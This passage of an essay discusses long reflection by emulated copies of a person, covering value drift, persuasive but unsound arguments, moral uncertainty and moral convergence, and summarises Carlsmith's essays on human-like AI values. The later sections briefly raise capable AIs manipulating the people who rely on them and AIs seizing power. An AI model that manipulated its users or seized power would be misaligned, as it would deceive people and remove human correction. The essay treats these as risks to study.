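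She might also change while she waits. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay in favor of emulation, concedes that a copy would tend to drift away from its original and would have to keep studying the original to remember what that person wanted. It adds that running a copy 10,000 times faster than the world around it might drive it insane. At that speed, Emma would get through a thousand years of thinking in about five weeks. But how much a mind changes presumably depends on the time it experiences. If each year of thinking carried a one-in-10,000 chance of lasting corruption, the chance over a thousand years would be about 10 percent, which is a far greater risk than the loss of a few galaxies.

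Saved files would help because the Emma of year 1,000 could restart the Emma of year 0 and try to explain her conclusions. It would be encouraging if the younger Emma agreed after hearing both sides, and a good reason to pause if she was horrified. But someone can approve each of a series of small changes and still end up far from her original views, so it would be safer to give a veto to people who had never been Emma.

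### Arguments that persuade without being right

A long reflection also exposes people to many more arguments, including the wrong but irresistible kind that Dai feared. As Shah's Alignment Newsletter explains, an attacker who uses such arguments can easily tell whether they have worked, because the victims start to act on the attacker's values. Defending against them is harder, because it isn't clear how to distinguish manipulation from useful information.

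Emma could cause this problem without any attacker. Suppose, with invented figures, that she generates a million unsound arguments and a thousand sound ones. Each sound argument convinces 60 percent of her copies. Most of the unsound ones convince nobody, but one in a thousand hits a blind spot and convinces 90 percent. If she ranks all the arguments by how many copies they convince, the top thousand will all be unsound. A wider search makes this worse because it finds more unsound arguments that hit blind spots.

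Copies can at least contain the damage from a bad argument. Emma could show a new argument to ten of them, keep the others away from it, and then make the ten defend it to people who had prepared objections. If the converts couldn't answer the objections, or refused to discuss them, she would have good reason to distrust the argument. But a bad argument that exploits a weakness in all her copies would still pass this test.

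### Acting while still unsure

Emma will sometimes have to choose before she has finished reflecting. Philosophers who work on *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what is right rather than about the facts, have proposed ways to make such choices. The best-known proposal adapts the usual method for evaluating risky bets. For each option, Emma multiplies its value under each moral view by her confidence in that view and adds up the results. She then picks the option with the highest total.

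Suppose someone could erase a thousand paused copies to free up storage. She is 90 percent sure that this harms nobody and brings a benefit of 10, but she sees a 10 percent chance that it is mass killing, with a value of −1,000. The expected value of erasing them is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91. Sensible people weigh a small chance of doing something terrible in this way, so she should keep the files even though she thinks they probably don't matter.

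The two views have no common unit, which is also the difficulty with Pettigrew's averages of present and future selves. If a killing on the second view counted for only a hundredth as much on the first view's scale, the total would be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and she should erase them. This method could also commit her to reckless bets if she had a slight belief in recklessness.

If she instead acted on the view she finds most likely, she would erase the files and ignore a 10 percent chance of mass killing. Bostrom and Ord proposed a gentler alternative, the *moral parliament*. Each view gets imaginary delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, and the delegates bargain. Delegates who think the files matter would give up a lot to save them, so the parliament might agree to move the files to cheaper storage. This approach suits Emma's situation because such bargains tend to avoid whatever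 any substantial group considers a catastrophe. But she still needs reasonable levels of confidence to start from. It would be a bad mistake to base them on how many of her copies held each view, since a thousand agreeing copies are hardly more evidence than one.

### Whether reflective people would end up agreeing

Reflection would be most reassuring if it led everyone to the same conclusions. Late in his life, Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories coincide, and compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. There is some evidence that people can agree on how to give moral advice while disagreeing about the moral question itself. In an exercise with 500 people chosen to represent the American population, Republicans and Democrats came to agree on the values a chatbot should use when someone asks it for advice about an abortion,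 despite their different views on abortion. About 71 percent of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. These results are encouraging, but it is easier to agree on advice to a stranger than on the future of the galaxy, and people can feel clearer without becoming more consistent.

Professional philosophers have reflected longer than most people, but they haven't converged. In a 2020 survey, roughly a third of them leaned towards each of the three main families of moral theory. Shah was pessimistic because thousands of years of effort have produced little consensus about what is good. Dai replied that this effort is a tiny fraction of the thinking the universe could support. Both points are fair, but neither helps predict what more thinking would find.

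Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that reflection would make the future go well only if most people reached the correct moral view and cared enough to act on it. They consider this unlikely. People may agree today largely because they need the same things, such as health, wealth and peace, almost whatever their ultimate aims. That agreement could disappear when technology lets them pursue those aims directly. Alexander makes a similar point with train lines that share a track and then separate. MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in bargaining between groups with different values, provided that nobody can gain by making threats.

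Even people who seem to want the same thing might eventually disagree. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that committed effective altruists seem alike partly because they share urgent problems, such as preventing vast suffering, but that each would probably build a slightly different ideal world.

Emma could test this by giving her copies the same library in different orders and comparing their conclusions a century later. If their conclusions differed greatly, she would have strong evidence that her "reflective" values depended on accidents. Agreement would be weaker evidence that they didn't, because the copies began with so much in common. Agreement between emulations of people from very different cultures would be much better evidence, at least that their values didn't depend on accidents of upbringing.

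### Carlsmith on questions that humans can't answer

The same difficulties arise for AI systems that aren't copies of anyone. Carlsmith, who now works on the values of Anthropic's AI, Claude, has written essays about how human such systems need to be. The essays give his own views, not the company's.

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), treats philosophy as a way to extend concepts beyond the cases in which people learned them. His main example is manipulation. A very capable AI might be able to predict how a person would react to anything it said, so it would constantly face questions about which ways of influencing people are acceptable. Often it couldn't ask people, because the situation might be too complicated to explain, there might be no time, or the AI might foresee that people would give opposite answers depending on how it presented the question.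 The last case is an ordinary framing effect, except that the questioner knows about it in advance and still has to choose a wording.

Carlsmith suspects many such questions have no objectively correct answer, but people still care how someone settles them. If so, an AI could be brilliant at reasoning and still extend "honesty" or "manipulation" in a way humans would never endorse. He expects advanced AIs to be capable of human-like philosophy, but worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. Having started with human concepts matters most for an AI in the most delicate cases, because small differences in a concept show up in edge cases.

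This is an argument for human-like minds, and Carlsmith names whole brain emulation as one way to get them. But he thinks people should first build AIs that reliably follow instructions and don't seize power, then use them to work out how to handle the delicate questions. People don't need subtle philosophy to see that killing everyone or lying about one's motives is wrong. Many strange cases also matter less than they seem to, since whatever makes it doubtful that something is alive may also make its life less important. Questions about manipulation can't wait, because people will be relying on AIs that could manipulate them during the later research.

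In his November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that an AI can follow instructions safely even if its motives are somewhat alien, so long as it behaves well in the situations it actually meets. But if people trusted an AI to optimize the whole future without correction, he argues, small flaws in its values could ruin nearly everything, even if its motives were human-like. By that standard, being human would make Emma a better adviser on what people mean by honesty or manipulation, but it wouldn't qualify her to allocate the galaxy by herself.
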